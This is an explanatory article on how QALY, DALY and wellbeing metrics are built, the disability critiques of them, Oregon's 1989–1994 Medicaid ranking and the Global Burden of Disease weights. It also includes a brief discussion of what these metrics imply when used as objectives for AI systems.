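# Disability critiques of welfare metrics and what they imply for AI objectives

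## What QALYs, DALYs and wellbeing scores measure

Welfare metrics are numbers that express how well, and often how long, people live. Health systems, charities and governments use them to compare outcomes that have no common unit, such as fewer migraines for some patients and later deaths from cancer for others. The most common are the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), the disability-adjusted life year (DALY) and scores of life satisfaction. Disability scholars and activists have long objected that these numbers undervalue disabled people's lives, while many health economists defend them as a consistent way to share out a limited budget. The dispute matters for AI because a system can be given such a number as its goal, and any flaws in the number then affect what the system does.

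### The three units

A QALY is a year of life multiplied by a quality weight, a number that equals 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead. To count the QALYs in a stretch of someone's life, an analyst splits it into health states, multiplies the time in each by its weight, and adds up the products:

QALYs = sum over health states of (years in the state × quality weight of the state)

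Two years at a weight of 0.5 therefore count the same as one year in full health. Adding weighted years makes sense only if equal steps on the scale are equally valuable, so that moving a person from 0.2 to 0.4 is worth as much as moving one from 0.6 to 0.8. Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, take this requirement from the health economist Milton Weinstein and colleagues. Weights can fall below 0 for states that people regard as worse than being dead.

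The DALY is a unit of loss, so a lower total is better:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Years of life lost are the number of deaths from a cause multiplied by the remaining life expectancy at the age of death. Years lived with disability are the time people spend with a condition multiplied by its disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a condition equivalent to death. The most widely used weights come from the Global Burden of Disease study, whose researchers surveyed the public about which of two people is healthier. Someone who lives for ten years with a condition of weight 0.4 accounts for 4 DALYs, and someone who dies ten years early accounts for 10. Preventing that early death averts 10 DALYs, but if the survivor has the condition, an analyst who also counts the years lived with it will subtract 4, leaving a gain of 6.

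Life-satisfaction scores leave the judgment to the person whose life it is. The usual survey question is how satisfied people are with their lives nowadays, from 0 for "not at all" to 10 for "completely". Such answers are the usual raw material of a wellbeing index. The unit that economists build on them is the WELLBY, one point on that scale for one person for one year:

WELLBYs = sum over people of (change in life satisfaction × years that the change lasts)

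Raising one person's life satisfaction from 5 to 7 for three years yields 6 WELLBYs. Saving a life is harder to score because the scale has no marked point for death, so the analyst has to choose one. If the analyst sets death at 0, ten more years at a satisfaction of 8 count as 80 WELLBYs, and ten more years at 6 count as 60. If the analyst sets death at 2, the totals are 60 and 40. With the same satisfaction scores, the value of the less satisfied person's years falls from three quarters of the other person's to two thirds.

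### How a state of health gets its weight

In England, deriving quality weights starts with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on what to fund, prefers it for adults. Patients rate their problems in five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Self-care means washing and dressing, as Sophie Cooper of NICE explains in *Better data for better decisions*, and usual activities means things like work, study or housework. The newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five levels in each area, from no problems to extreme problems or being unable to do something. The answers form one of 3,125 five-digit codes, from 11111 for full health to 55555 for the worst state.

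Patients only describe their health state. Members of the public set its weight, through a method called the time trade-off. An interviewer asks a participant to compare living in that state for ten years and then dying with living a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the healthy life until the participant finds the two equally good. If that happens at six years, the participant would give up four of the ten years to avoid the state, and its weight is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6.

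For some states, a participant would rather die at once than live the ten years. The interviewer then adds ten healthy years before the ten years in that state and again offers a shorter healthy life instead. If the participant finds five healthy years as good as ten healthy years followed by ten in the state, the state's value is (5 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.5. The lowest possible value is −1.

The current UK weights are based on 1,200 such interviews, nearly all by video call (Rowen and colleagues, *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, 2026). The sample matched the adult population in age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic group and distribution across the four nations. Each participant valued ten health states. The interviews covered only 102 of the 3,125 possible states, and a statistical model estimated values for the rest. In the resulting value set, a patient's score starts at 1 and falls by a set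 amount for each problem, depending on the area of health and the severity (ISPOR, *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?*, 2026).

Manski, who sat on the study's steering group, and Mullahy, who sat on its quality-control team, object to the researchers' use of a Tobit model. The model treats an answer of −1 as possibly hiding a lower value that the interview didn't allow, and it assumes that the underlying values follow a bell curve. If they don't, the estimates can be badly wrong. The worst state averages −0.480 in the raw answers and has a value of −0.567 in the published value set. The assumption about hidden answers lowers estimates in the same way.

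The new weights replace a set based on interviews from the early 1990s, and the public's priorities appear to have changed since then. According to *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, a commentary from the research organisation Office of Health Economics, problems with mobility and self-care now count for relatively less, while anxiety, depression and trouble with usual activities count for more. Pain remains the largest concern. Some of the shift may come from the new questionnaire and interview method.

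### Ten years that count as six

A person with the code 25331 has slight problems walking about, is unable to wash or dress, has moderate problems with usual activities and moderate pain, and has no anxiety or depression. The 84 participants who valued this state put it at 0.599 on average, so 0.6 is a realistic weight. Suppose a treatment gives this person and a nondisabled person in full health ten more years of life each.

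Nondisabled person: 10 years × 1 = 10 QALYs

Disabled person: 10 years × 0.6 = 6 QALYs

The gap can affect which treatments are funded. NICE (2026) divides the extra cost of a treatment by the extra QALYs it yields, and the usual ceiling in its appraisals is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained. If the ten years cost £250,000, the cost per QALY is £25,000 for the nondisabled person, which is within that range, and about £41,700 for the disabled person, which is above it. NICE appraises treatments for groups of patients, not individuals, so the difference matters when a whole group has the lower weight. Its committees can also multiply the QALY gains by 1.2 or 1.7 when a condition is severe, which helps treatments for severely ill patients. But if the same multiplier applies to both people in the example, the ratio between their gains stays at ten to six.

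This kind of calculation is now normal in rich countries. *QALY use in selected OECD countries* (Wahl, Siersbæk and colleagues, 2026), a survey paid for by the American drug industry's association, found that 15 of 19 health systems formally use QALYs when deciding which medicines to fund or at what price. The 15 are Australia, Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Austria, Germany, Israel and Switzerland use QALYs informally, if at all. The survey did not cover the United States, where the law restricts their use.

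Higher weights for health states would not necessarily benefit disabled people. The new British value set raises most of them. Biz, Alava and Wailoo (2026) report in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* that the average across all possible states rose from 0.137 under the old set to 0.322 under the new one. They then recalculated 39 past NICE decisions. QALYs from the 17 cancer treatments rose by 12.5% on average, while those from the 11 treatments that eased a condition other than cancer without lengthening life fell by 37.5%.

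Both results follow from the formula. If a state's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the value of ten extra years in that state rises from 4 QALYs to 6. But the value of relieving someone of the condition for ten years falls from 6 QALYs to 4, because the state is now closer to full health. In *Modular update* (2026), an equality assessment of the change, NICE concedes that it will probably do disproportionate harm to disabled people whose treatments improve life without prolonging it. A wider review of recent appraisals found such treatments for multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease and hearing loss, among other conditions. People with cancer, which British law also classes as a disability, stand to gain. NICE defended the new weights as a more accurate record of what the public values, promised to brief its committees on the groups at risk, and confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt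 the weights, according to Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an account from the British drug industry's trade body.

### Models of disability

Whether a weight below 1 is a mistake depends partly on what disability is. On the medical model, it is a defect or loss in a person's body or mind, and the remedy is treatment. On the social model, people have impairments like deafness or a spinal injury, but disability is the barriers that society puts in their way, such as steps, films without captions and employers who will not adjust a job. A separate dispute is about wellbeing. The bad-difference view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) calls the Harm View, is that having a disability typically makes a person's life go worse. Many of its defenders hold that this would be true even in a society without prejudice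 or bad design, which is hard to check because nobody has seen such a society and people disagree about what it would look like. The mere-difference view is that disability does not by itself make a life worse, though it may bring particular disadvantages. Its defenders compare disability to sex or sexual orientation. According to the entry, the two views are closer than they sound. Few philosophers still think of disability as typically a tragedy, and the remaining question is whether it is, in general, harmful to some degree.

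### From a measure to an objective

A NICE committee sees the cost per QALY next to other evidence, and it can recommend a treatment for reasons that the figure leaves out. A QALY total becomes an objective when someone trains or instructs an AI system to make it as large as possible. Designers may write the objective down as a formula or have the system learn it from people's judgments. Either way, the system compares the actions open to it and takes the one with the highest total:

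choose the action *a* for which W(*a*) = (QALYs of person 1 under *a*) + (QALYs of person 2 under *a*) + … is largest

When a system maximizes the sum, considerations outside it have no influence unless the designers add them as separate rules, and small differences can decide the outcome. Participants in the British study valued slight pain, with no other problem, at 0.947. If one place for treatment is left, and either of two patients would gain ten years from it, the total is 10 when the pain-free patient gets the place and about 9.5 when the patient with slight pain does. The system would therefore always pick the pain-free patient, whereas a lottery would give each an even chance.

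Disability matters to such an objective in who gives the ratings, what they rate, and how the designers add up the ratings and maximize the total.

The people whose ratings set QALY weights are mostly imagining a health state they are not in, and their answers often differ from those of people who live in it. OHE notes that participants think about their own health and are not asked how a health service should divide its resources, though their answers influence that decision. *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan for the British study, which provided for participants with and without health problems but set no quota for disabled people. Interviewers were told to stop any interview that a participant could not complete because of cognitive ability or distress, and to exclude it from the analysis. That rule is reasonable for getting usable data,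 but it removes some people with intellectual disabilities from the group that sets the weights. The opening practice question used needing a wheelchair as its example of a health problem. Life-satisfaction surveys don't ask people to imagine another health state, but they also miss people who cannot answer the question.

The raters see a short description of a health state, with nothing about the person's setting. A person with the code 25331 may live in an adapted flat with a good assistant or on the third floor of a building without a lift. A rater who gives up four years to avoid that state may be thinking of the pain, the prospect of depending on a badly run care service, or other people's pity. The value is 0.6 in each case, and the QALY calculation counts all of the missing 0.4 as a loss of health. On the social model, the building and the care service cause part of that loss. An AI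 system with this objective could get credit for installing a lift, but only if the lift changed the person's answers to the five questions.

Combining ratings into a single weight also involves a choice, because raters disagree widely. The code 55333 describes someone who cannot walk about, wash or dress and has moderate problems in the other three areas. Of the 88 participants who valued this state, at least a quarter placed it below being dead, and at least a quarter put it at around 0.7 or higher. The mean rating is 0.228, while the median, or middle rating, is about 0.5. Ten years in that state are worth 2.3 QALYs if the analyst uses the mean and about 5 if the analyst uses the median. Manski and Mullahy call it indefensible to treat maximizing mean welfare as the only reasonable way to judge a policy. They propose ranking policies by a chosen quantile of welfare, such as the median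 or the level that a quarter of people fall below. A planner who cares more about inequality would choose a lower quantile. Such a rule would keep a minority of extreme ratings from pulling a weight down, but the ratings would still come from the same 88 people, and the median would still count ten years of this person's life as about five.

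## Oregon's ranked list of treatments, 1989 to 1994

Oregon was the first government to try to decide what a whole public health programme would cover by calculating the cost of each gain in quality of life. The programme was Medicaid, which the states run with federal money to provide health cover for poor Americans. In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid and spent the money on care for pregnant women instead. Later that year Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia who needed a bone marrow transplant, died amid much publicity. Legislators began looking for a way to set priorities that they could defend in public.

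This led Oregon to pass the Basic Health Services Act in 1989. Until then, a family on welfare generally needed an income below half the federal poverty level to qualify for Medicaid. The act opened the programme to every legal resident below the full poverty level, which was $11,570 a year for a family of three in 1992, and the state planned to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (OTA, 1992), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, describes the plan. An 11-member Health Services Commission would rank treatments by importance, and the legislature would fund the list down to the line where the budget ran out. If money fell short, the state had to find more or cut treatments from the bottom of the list, because it could not remove people from the programme or pay doctors less.

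The state expected to add about 120,000 people this way. Kotulski, an Oregon legislator quoted in the Pink Sheet, argued that every state already rationed health care, but "by eligibility, by income".

### The formula and the telephone survey

The commission ranked pairs, each made up of a condition and a treatment, such as appendicitis and the removal of the appendix. Fifty volunteer groups of doctors and other practitioners drew up about 1,600 pairs, which the commission later merged into 709. For its first draft, in May 1990, it used this formula:

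priority score = C ÷ (NB × D)

C is the cost of the treatment, NB is its net benefit (the average improvement in quality of life) and D is the number of years the benefit lasts. NB × D is a number of QALYs, so the score is a cost per QALY. The treatments with the lowest scores ranked highest.

To find the net benefit, practitioners estimated how likely a typical patient was to be dead, in perfect health or in one of up to three states in between after five years, with and without treatment. The commission multiplied each probability by the quality weight of the state. For surgery on children's chronic ear infections, OTA gives these figures:

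Without surgery: (0.50 × 1) + (0.25 × 0.571) + (0.10 × 0.783) + (0.15 × 0) = 0.721

With surgery: (0.91 × 1) + (0.05 × 0.571) + (0.03 × 0.783) + (0.01 × 0) = 0.962

The net benefit is 0.241, which comes to 16.6 QALYs over 69 years. At $1,500 per operation, the score is about $90 per QALY. Much of the gain comes from a fall in the estimated risk of death from 15% to 1%, which seems large for an ear infection. OTA found that the practitioners' estimates sometimes conflicted with published evidence.

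The weights came from an adapted version of the Quality of Well-Being scale, which the psychologist Robert Kaplan and colleagues had developed in California. The scale starts at 1 for perfect health and subtracts amounts for limitations in mobility, physical activity and social activity, and for the person's main symptom. Oregon shortened the scale's descriptions for telephone interviews and collected its own ratings. According to *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to OTA's evaluation, interviewers reached 1,001 residents in early 1990. They asked people to imagine having a problem permanently and to rate that life from 0, "as bad as death", to 100 for good health. Respondents did not have to choose between a longer life and better health, as they would in a time trade-off.

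Some of the resulting deductions are below. The last two columns separate people who had never had the problem from those who had.

| Problem | Everyone | Never had it | Had had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing glasses or contact lenses | 0.055 | 0.078 | 0.044 |
| Trouble learning, remembering or thinking clearly | 0.367 | 0.375 | 0.314 |
| Stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea | 0.370 | 0.387 | 0.346 |
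| Using a walker or a wheelchair under one's own control | 0.373 | 0.385 | 0.238 |
| Being in bed or in a wheelchair that someone else controls | 0.560 | 0.564 | 0.504 |

On these figures, using a wheelchair is about as bad as permanent stomach trouble. In Kaplan's California study, the deduction for using a wheelchair without help was only 0.060. The appendix attributes the gap to how Oregon asked its questions. Interviewers described several limitations together, then dropped them one at a time. Analysts took the difference between successive ratings as the weight of the dropped item. The wheelchair was the last item left in each series, so analysts compared it with perfect health and assigned it all of the remaining loss.

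Many people also found the questions confusing. About 38% gave answers that contradicted each other, for example by rating life with a wheelchair as worse than life with a wheelchair and a further limitation. Half of respondents at or below the poverty level, whom the plan was meant to serve, gave contradictory answers. OTA concluded that such ratings were not yet fit for setting priorities.

### Corrections by hand

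The commission rejected its first draft of the list. In *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, DiPrete and Coffman, two officials who worked on the plan, recall that the ranking conflicted with the judgment of every commissioner. Cheap, effective treatments for minor problems, such as teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately expensive and moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions.

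Suppose, for example, that a dental treatment costs $40 and improves quality of life by 0.1 for five years. It yields 0.5 QALYs, at $80 per QALY. An operation costs $5,000 and gives a patient who would otherwise die 40 more years at a quality weight of 0.9. It yields 36 QALYs, at $139 per QALY. The operation gives its patient 72 times as many QALYs as the dental treatment but ranks lower because each QALY costs more.

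Better data would not change this result, because the order is correct if the goal is to gain the most QALYs for the money. For $5,000 the state could treat 125 dental patients and gain 62.5 QALYs instead of 36. The commissioners did not believe that straightening 125 people's teeth was worth more than saving a life, but the formula had no term for how much was at stake for each person. The law called for a ranking by importance, and according to DiPrete and Coffman, the calculation could measure what it cost to remedy a condition but not how much the remedy mattered.

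The commission started again and dropped the cost formula. It sorted the condition-treatment pairs into 17 categories and ranked the categories after public hearings and 47 community meetings. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that prevent death without full recovery third. Within each category, the commissioners ordered pairs by net benefit. They then went through the list line by line and moved any pair that seemed misplaced.

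Commission staff estimated that this last step affected about a quarter of the pairs. OTA compared the list before and after and found that 53% of the pairs had moved by at least 25 places and 24% by at least 100. Although the survey had taken a great deal of work, it had little influence on the final order, which depended mostly on the commissioners' judgment.

Oregon's officials discovered that they did not endorse their formula only when they saw the ranking it produced. They were able to see it because the ranking was a list that 11 people could read before the state spent any money. They then corrected individual lines but could not state a rule that would have produced those corrections. An AI system that maximized the 1990 formula one patient at a time would have acted on the same priorities, and its designers might never have seen the full ranking.

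The corrections also disadvantaged some disabled people. The legislature agreed to fund the first 587 of the 709 pairs. *Bush pulls plug; Oregon plan DOA* (1992), an Oregon newspaper editorial, described the other 122 as including illnesses that clear up untreated or respond to home care, and the final stages of terminal illness. But the commissioners had also moved cochlear implants for hearing loss below the funding cutoff, from line 518 to line 689. They had done the same with medical care for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that causes progressive paralysis, moving it from line 235 to line 609. OTA thought the commission had probably put ALS care in the wrong category to begin with.

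### The refusal of August 1992

Oregon needed a federal waiver to depart from the usual Medicaid rules. Louis Sullivan, George H. W. Bush's health secretary, refused it on 3 August 1992. He cited the Americans with Disabilities Act, which bans discrimination against disabled people and had come into force weeks before.

In the legal analysis sent with the refusal, HHS (1992), the federal health department, objected mainly to the telephone survey. It wrote that the survey quantified "stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities". It cited an article by the physician David Hadorn, among other work, for the finding that people without a given disability systematically undervalue the lives of people who have it. Oregon's commission had also reported that people who had experienced a problem thought it less severe than others did. The department also used Oregon's calculation that replacing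 every survey value with 0.5 would move more than 120 treatments by at least 30 places, and one by 161.

Besides the survey, HHS objected to the commissioners' reliance on "quality of life" and "ability to function" when ranking categories and adjusting lines. It argued that these values favour people whom treatment restores to independence over people who will remain disabled. It also objected that the plan would pay for liver transplants for cirrhosis except when the cause was alcoholism, which the department treated as a disability. Oregon had offered no medical reason for the exception. HHS wrote that the state could still consider cost and other neutral factors that did not particularly exclude disabled people.

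### Did the refusal misread the method?

The commissioners did not think their method was biased against anyone, according to DiPrete and Coffman, who describe the refusal as an unforeseen political problem. According to HHS's summary, Oregon's lawyers did not dispute that the survey let bias in, but they argued that its effect on the list was limited.

OTA's figures mostly support the lawyers. Its analysts re-ranked the pairs within their categories, using only the ratings of people who had experienced each problem. Just 45 pairs moved by ten places or more, and six crossed line 587, three in each direction. This test is fairer than using a constant of 0.5, which removes the public's prejudices but also any difference between needing glasses and being unable to leave bed. HHS argued, however, that the legislature would redraw the line every two years, so a change of rank that made no difference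 in one budget could deprive people of a treatment in the next.

The direction of the bias is also less obvious than the refusal implied. As with the new British weights, rating a condition as milder reduces the benefit of relieving it and increases the benefit of saving people who have it. When the ratings come from people who had used a walker or wheelchair, the benefit of preventing the need for one falls from 0.385 to 0.238. OTA found that such ratings usually moved treatments down the list for this reason. But the benefit of saving someone who will then use a wheelchair rises from 0.615 to 0.762. Stereotypes therefore raised the priority of preventing disability and lowered the priority of saving people who would live with it. The charge of discrimination is strongest for the second effect.

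Oregon's plan was milder than its formula. The list ranked pairs of conditions and treatments rather than patients, so a wheelchair user with appendicitis would have had the same cover as anyone else with appendicitis. Of the 61 pairs in the category for treatments that prevent death without full recovery, all but one stayed above the coverage cutoff. The department was right about whose opinions the weights recorded, but it overstated how much the weights had shaped the list. Its objection to the commissioners' use of "ability to function" was stronger, because their judgments had moved far more pairs than the survey had.

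Sullivan insisted that he supported expanding coverage. In a letter to the *New York Times*, he wrote that many groups representing disabled people had objected to the plan, and that someone would have sued Oregon if he had approved it.

### What Oregon removed, and what came back

To win approval, the commission had to remove everything that came from the telephone survey. DiPrete and Coffman recall that the only factors federal officials would accept as objective were whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The new Clinton administration approved a revised plan in March 1993. According to NASHP's *Breakthrough or Barrier?*, the administration still had concerns about the disability law and asked for further changes, based on a Justice Department opinion from January. The plan took effect in 1994.

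After the weights and most measures of outcome were removed, the commissioners relied more on their own judgment. DiPrete and Coffman write that many of the values from the survey and the public meetings returned through that judgment. A critic could have checked the deduction of 0.373 for a wheelchair against the answers of wheelchair users, but a commissioner's sense of what mattered included no such figure to check.

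Numbers returned in 2006, when the commission adopted a new formula:

score = category weight × (sum of five impact scores) × effectiveness × need for medical services

The category weights run from 100 for maternity and newborn care to 1 for care that makes no real difference. The impact scores cover healthy years lost, suffering, effects on other people, the vulnerability of the group affected and the prevention of complications. Cost is used only to break ties. The formula incorporates, though not completely, the judgments of importance that commissioners once imposed by hand. The State of Oregon's *Prioritization Methodology* describes the category weights as giving an appropriate adjustment "in the majority of the cases".

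This formula doesn't directly use a public survey of health states, but disability advocates maintain that Oregon never stopped using QALYs. Israel and van Geertruyden, writing for a patients' coalition, assert that the state still uses QALY-based cost-effectiveness analysis to decide its list. When the waiver came up for renewal in 2022, 62 organizations repeated Sullivan's objection in a letter published by AAKP (2022), a kidney patients' association, and criticized the state for defending its use of QALYs. Two years later, a committee of the Oregon House voted for a bill to ban QALYs from the ranking. Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, thanked the committee's members and sent them the 1992 refusal for the record.

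## The disability weights of the Global Burden of Disease study

While Oregon was revising its list, researchers working with the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) were developing the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which estimates in DALYs how much health people worldwide lose to each disease and injury. The study needs a disability weight for every condition, from tooth decay to schizophrenia. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, an overview of both measures, explains that for the first version, a panel of public health experts sorted conditions into six classes by how far they limited activities like work, recreation and having children. A revision published in 1996 replaced the classes with direct questions about how many people's lives to extend, which drew the sharpest criticism from disability advocates.

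### A thousand healthy people

*Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) reports that ten health experts set the 1996 weights, which covered 483 health states. The experts valued 22 conditions with a method called the person trade-off and placed the rest by comparing them with those 22.

The person trade-off consisted of two questions. Killick, in *Mistaking the Map for the Territory*, a Harvard student paper that attacks the DALY, reproduces the first. A decision maker can afford only one of two programmes. One gives 1,000 healthy people exactly one more year of life, and the other gives a year to *n* people with a condition such as blindness. Everyone in the group that misses out dies today. The panellist chooses the *n* that makes the programmes equally good, which gives the weight:

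disability weight = 1 − (1,000 ÷ *n*)

The second question compared the same extra year for 1,000 healthy people with curing *m* people of the condition for a year:

disability weight = 1,000 ÷ *m*

The GBD's weight for blindness was 0.6, which corresponds to an answer of 2,500 to the first question and about 1,667 to the second. A year of life for 2,500 blind people therefore counted the same as a year for 1,000 people in full health.

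Panellists had to make their two answers yield the same weight. Suppose a panellist thinks blind and sighted people have an equal claim to be saved, so saving 1,000 blind people is as good as saving 1,000 sighted people. That answer of 1,000 gives a weight of 0. Suppose the panellist also thinks curing 5,000 people of blindness for a year is as good as saving 1,000 lives for a year. That answer of 5,000 gives a weight of 0.2. To keep the weight of 0.2, the panellist must raise the first answer to 1,250 and so accept that blind people's lives count for less. The panellist can keep the first answer only by saying that no number of cures would be worth as much as the 1,000 lives.

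Arnesen and Nord (1999), in *The value of DALY life*, objected that this step forced people to violate their own ethical beliefs and devalue disabled people's lives. Arnesen and Nord had attended a training session in Rotterdam in May 1998. Killick recounts that anyone who answered 1,000 to the first question was told that this was unreasonable, because it implied no need to spend money on disabled people. Six of the 11 participants they later surveyed felt the organisers had led them towards particular answers.

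The session's organisers, Essink-Bot and colleagues, complained that the survey had left them out. Arnesen and Nord replied that it made no sense to ask organisers how it felt to be a participant. The sample of eleven was small, and the critics chose whom to ask, but their objection doesn't depend on the survey. Essink-Bot and colleagues agreed that the two questions were different and need not produce the same value.

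They still rejected the charge that DALYs treat disabled people's lives as worth less. They argued that the weights express how severe a condition is, and that without them, preventing or curing a disability would count for nothing, which would discriminate against disabled people when governments share out money. This is a good argument for having weights, but it doesn't justify the first question, since the second can produce a weight by itself. Arnesen and Nord also quoted a 1997 defence of the DALY by its creator, Christopher Murray, and a colleague, which reported that people prefer, after deliberation, "to extend the life of healthy individuals rather than those" in worse health. By 1999, according to Arnesen and Nord, Murray had accepted that the questions were a mistake.

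The experts' weights were fairly stable. *Disability Weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that nine other groups produced results that correlated well with those of the original panel in Geneva. But the groups may have agreed partly because they followed the same procedure. *The burden of disease and injury in the United States 1996*, which repeated the exercise with 35 American volunteers, acknowledges that measuring the burden of disease is "not a morally neutral exercise".

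### Which person is healthier?

For the 2010 study, the GBD's researchers read people short descriptions of two imaginary individuals and asked which one was healthier, instead of asking whose lives to extend, as they had before. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) describes surveys of 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online. Together the surveys covered 220 health states. The descriptions used everyday language and, in the household surveys, had at most 35 words.

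The researchers turned these choices into scores with a probit model, which infers the distance between two states from how much people disagree about them:

share who judge A healthier than B = Φ(score of A − score of B)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. If people split evenly, A and B have the same score. A's score is about 0.5 higher than B's if 69% choose A, and about 1 higher if 84% do. The model fits all the scores together, so it can put two states on the same scale even if nobody compared them directly. AI developers use pairwise choices in a similar way to train reward models.

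These scores show how much healthier one state is than another, but not how any state compares with death. To find that out, the researchers asked some of the online respondents to compare the benefits of programmes that save lives with those of programmes that prevent an illness. They used the answers, which covered 30 states, to convert the scores for all 220 into weights between 0 and 1.

The ranking of conditions by severity is much better supported than where they fall on the scale between full health and death. Each country's results correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or higher, except Bangladesh's, at 0.75. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* reports a 2013 survey in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, which produced weights within the earlier margins of error for 141 of 172 health states. But many of these respondents seemed to answer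 the questions about life-saving programmes at random. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) therefore reused the online answers from the 2010 study. Those came from a self-selected group, and 93% of all respondents to that online survey had higher education. The household surveys had not included the questions about life-saving programmes, so nobody knows whether people in Tanzania and the United States would trade deaths against disabilities at the same rate.

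### How a few words changed the weights

The table compares three sets of weights. The earlier figures for blindness and hearing loss come from WHO's 2004 update, and the figure for paraplegia is from 1996.

| Condition | Earlier weight | 2010 study | 2013 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.195 | 0.187 |
| Profound hearing loss | up to 0.33 | 0.031 | 0.204 |
| Paraplegia, treated | 0.725 | 0.047 | 0.296 |
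| Paraplegia, untreated | 0.725 | 0.440 | 0.623 |

The weight for blindness fell by two thirds and stayed there. Salomon and colleagues suggest this is partly because respondents were asked who was healthier. Someone who cannot see may be in excellent health, so a respondent who would dread going blind can still judge a blind person healthier than a person in pain. In the 2010 weights, blindness was rated milder than severe acute neck pain, which had a weight of 0.221. Konrad Pesudovs and Hugh Taylor, two eye specialists among the paper's many co-authors, led a campaign to have the weight for blindness reassessed, according to Flinders University's *Blindness more than a pain in the neck* (2013). They objected that the weight was too low, the opposite of disability advocates' usual complaint. As with QALYs, a lower weight reduces the value assigned to preventing the condition.

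The weights for hearing loss and paraplegia fell and then rose again because the researchers rewrote the descriptions of these conditions. The 2010 description of severe hearing loss had left out difficulties in communicating and relating to other people. Adding them raised the weight for complete hearing loss from 0.033 to 0.215. The researchers also added incontinence to the descriptions of spinal cord injuries, and the weight for treated paraplegia became six times as high.

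Ten years with treated paraplegia counted as 0.47 DALYs under the 2010 weight and 2.96 under the 2013 weight. If an analyst subtracts these losses from the benefit of saving someone who will live those ten years with paraplegia, the benefit drops from about 9.5 DALYs under the 2010 weight to 7 under the 2013 weight. The correction made the description more accurate, because incontinence is a common effect of spinal injury, but it also shows how much a person's measured health can depend on one phrase in the description.

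The GBD now has estimates for years up to 2023. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* reports that later GBD revisions have continued to use the answers of more than 60,000 members of the public. That number matches the combined size of the 2010 and 2013 samples, so the 2013 column is the best published guide to the weights in current use, although the researchers can re-estimate any weight when new evidence arrives.

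### One weight for every place

Disability weights, like QALY weights, ignore a person's surroundings, so treated paraplegia has a weight of 0.296 everywhere. Killick, who writes as a disabled person, objects that DALYs place "the source of our suffering within our bodies" and ignore the society around them. Poverty makes the problem worse. Most neglected tropical diseases, such as parasitic infections, rarely kill, so their measured burden depends heavily on their disability weights. King and Bertino (2008) argue in *Asymmetries of Poverty* that the GBD's valuations underestimate this burden.

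Salomon and colleagues reply that the agreement between countries suggests such worries are overstated. But respondents everywhere read the same descriptions, which deliberately left out the setting. Their agreement shows that people in Lima and rural Bangladesh judge a short text in similar ways, but it can't show that paraplegia limits people equally in both places. The researchers acknowledge that short descriptions may have exaggerated the agreement by removing details on which people would have differed.

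The weights partly reflect circumstances. In the 2013 set, losing both legs has a weight of 0.443 without treatment and 0.088 with it, so treating one person averts about 0.36 DALYs a year. A ramp at that person's workplace averts none, because it does not change their health state.

The descriptions of conditions can include social barriers, which the weights then count as part of the condition. According to Killick, the description of facial disfigurement mentioned that the person's appearance makes others uncomfortable, and the one for intellectual disability mentioned being unable to raise children without help. The most severe level of disfigurement has a weight of 0.405 even without pain or itching, and some of that weight reflects how strangers behave. The researchers suspected a similar problem with drug addiction, where naming the drug may have led respondents to express disapproval.

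In 2010 the GBD dropped two other features of the early DALY. The original formula gave less value to years lived in childhood and old age, so a year at 70 counted for 46% of a year at 25. It also discounted future years by 3% a year, which reduced 50 years of healthy life to the equivalent of about 26. Anand and Hanson (1997), in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, found the implications of both unacceptable. Discounting especially disadvantaged programmes that spare a child a lifelong impairment, since most of their benefit comes decades later.

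The GBD still uses the term "disability", though it invites misunderstanding. In the study it means any loss of health, however brief, so a week of diarrhoea is a disability. WHO's classification of disability describes an interaction between a person and an environment, which a diagnosis alone cannot capture. A reader who takes "disability-adjusted" in the everyday sense will conclude that the study places a lower value on the lives of disabled people in particular. A different name would prevent that confusion but would not change any of the weights.

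### Loss of health and loss of welfare

The designers' main reply to all these objections is that the weights measure loss of health, not welfare. Welfare is how well a person's life goes overall, and it depends on income, friends, work and much else besides health. Salomon and colleagues give an example in which the same loss of health may reduce people's welfare far more in a society without disability insurance than in one with it. They admit that the 1990 study did not clearly separate health from welfare, but the question about which person is healthier was meant to do so.

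Killick adds up the weights for his own mild motor impairment, attention deficit disorder and mild depressive episodes, gets 0.2, and calculates that he has lost 5.4 of his 27 years. In doing so, he counts himself as depressed continuously since birth. He also reads the result as a judgement of how far his life is worth living. According to the designers, it estimates only lost health, and a person who scores 0.2 could have a better life than someone who scores 0.

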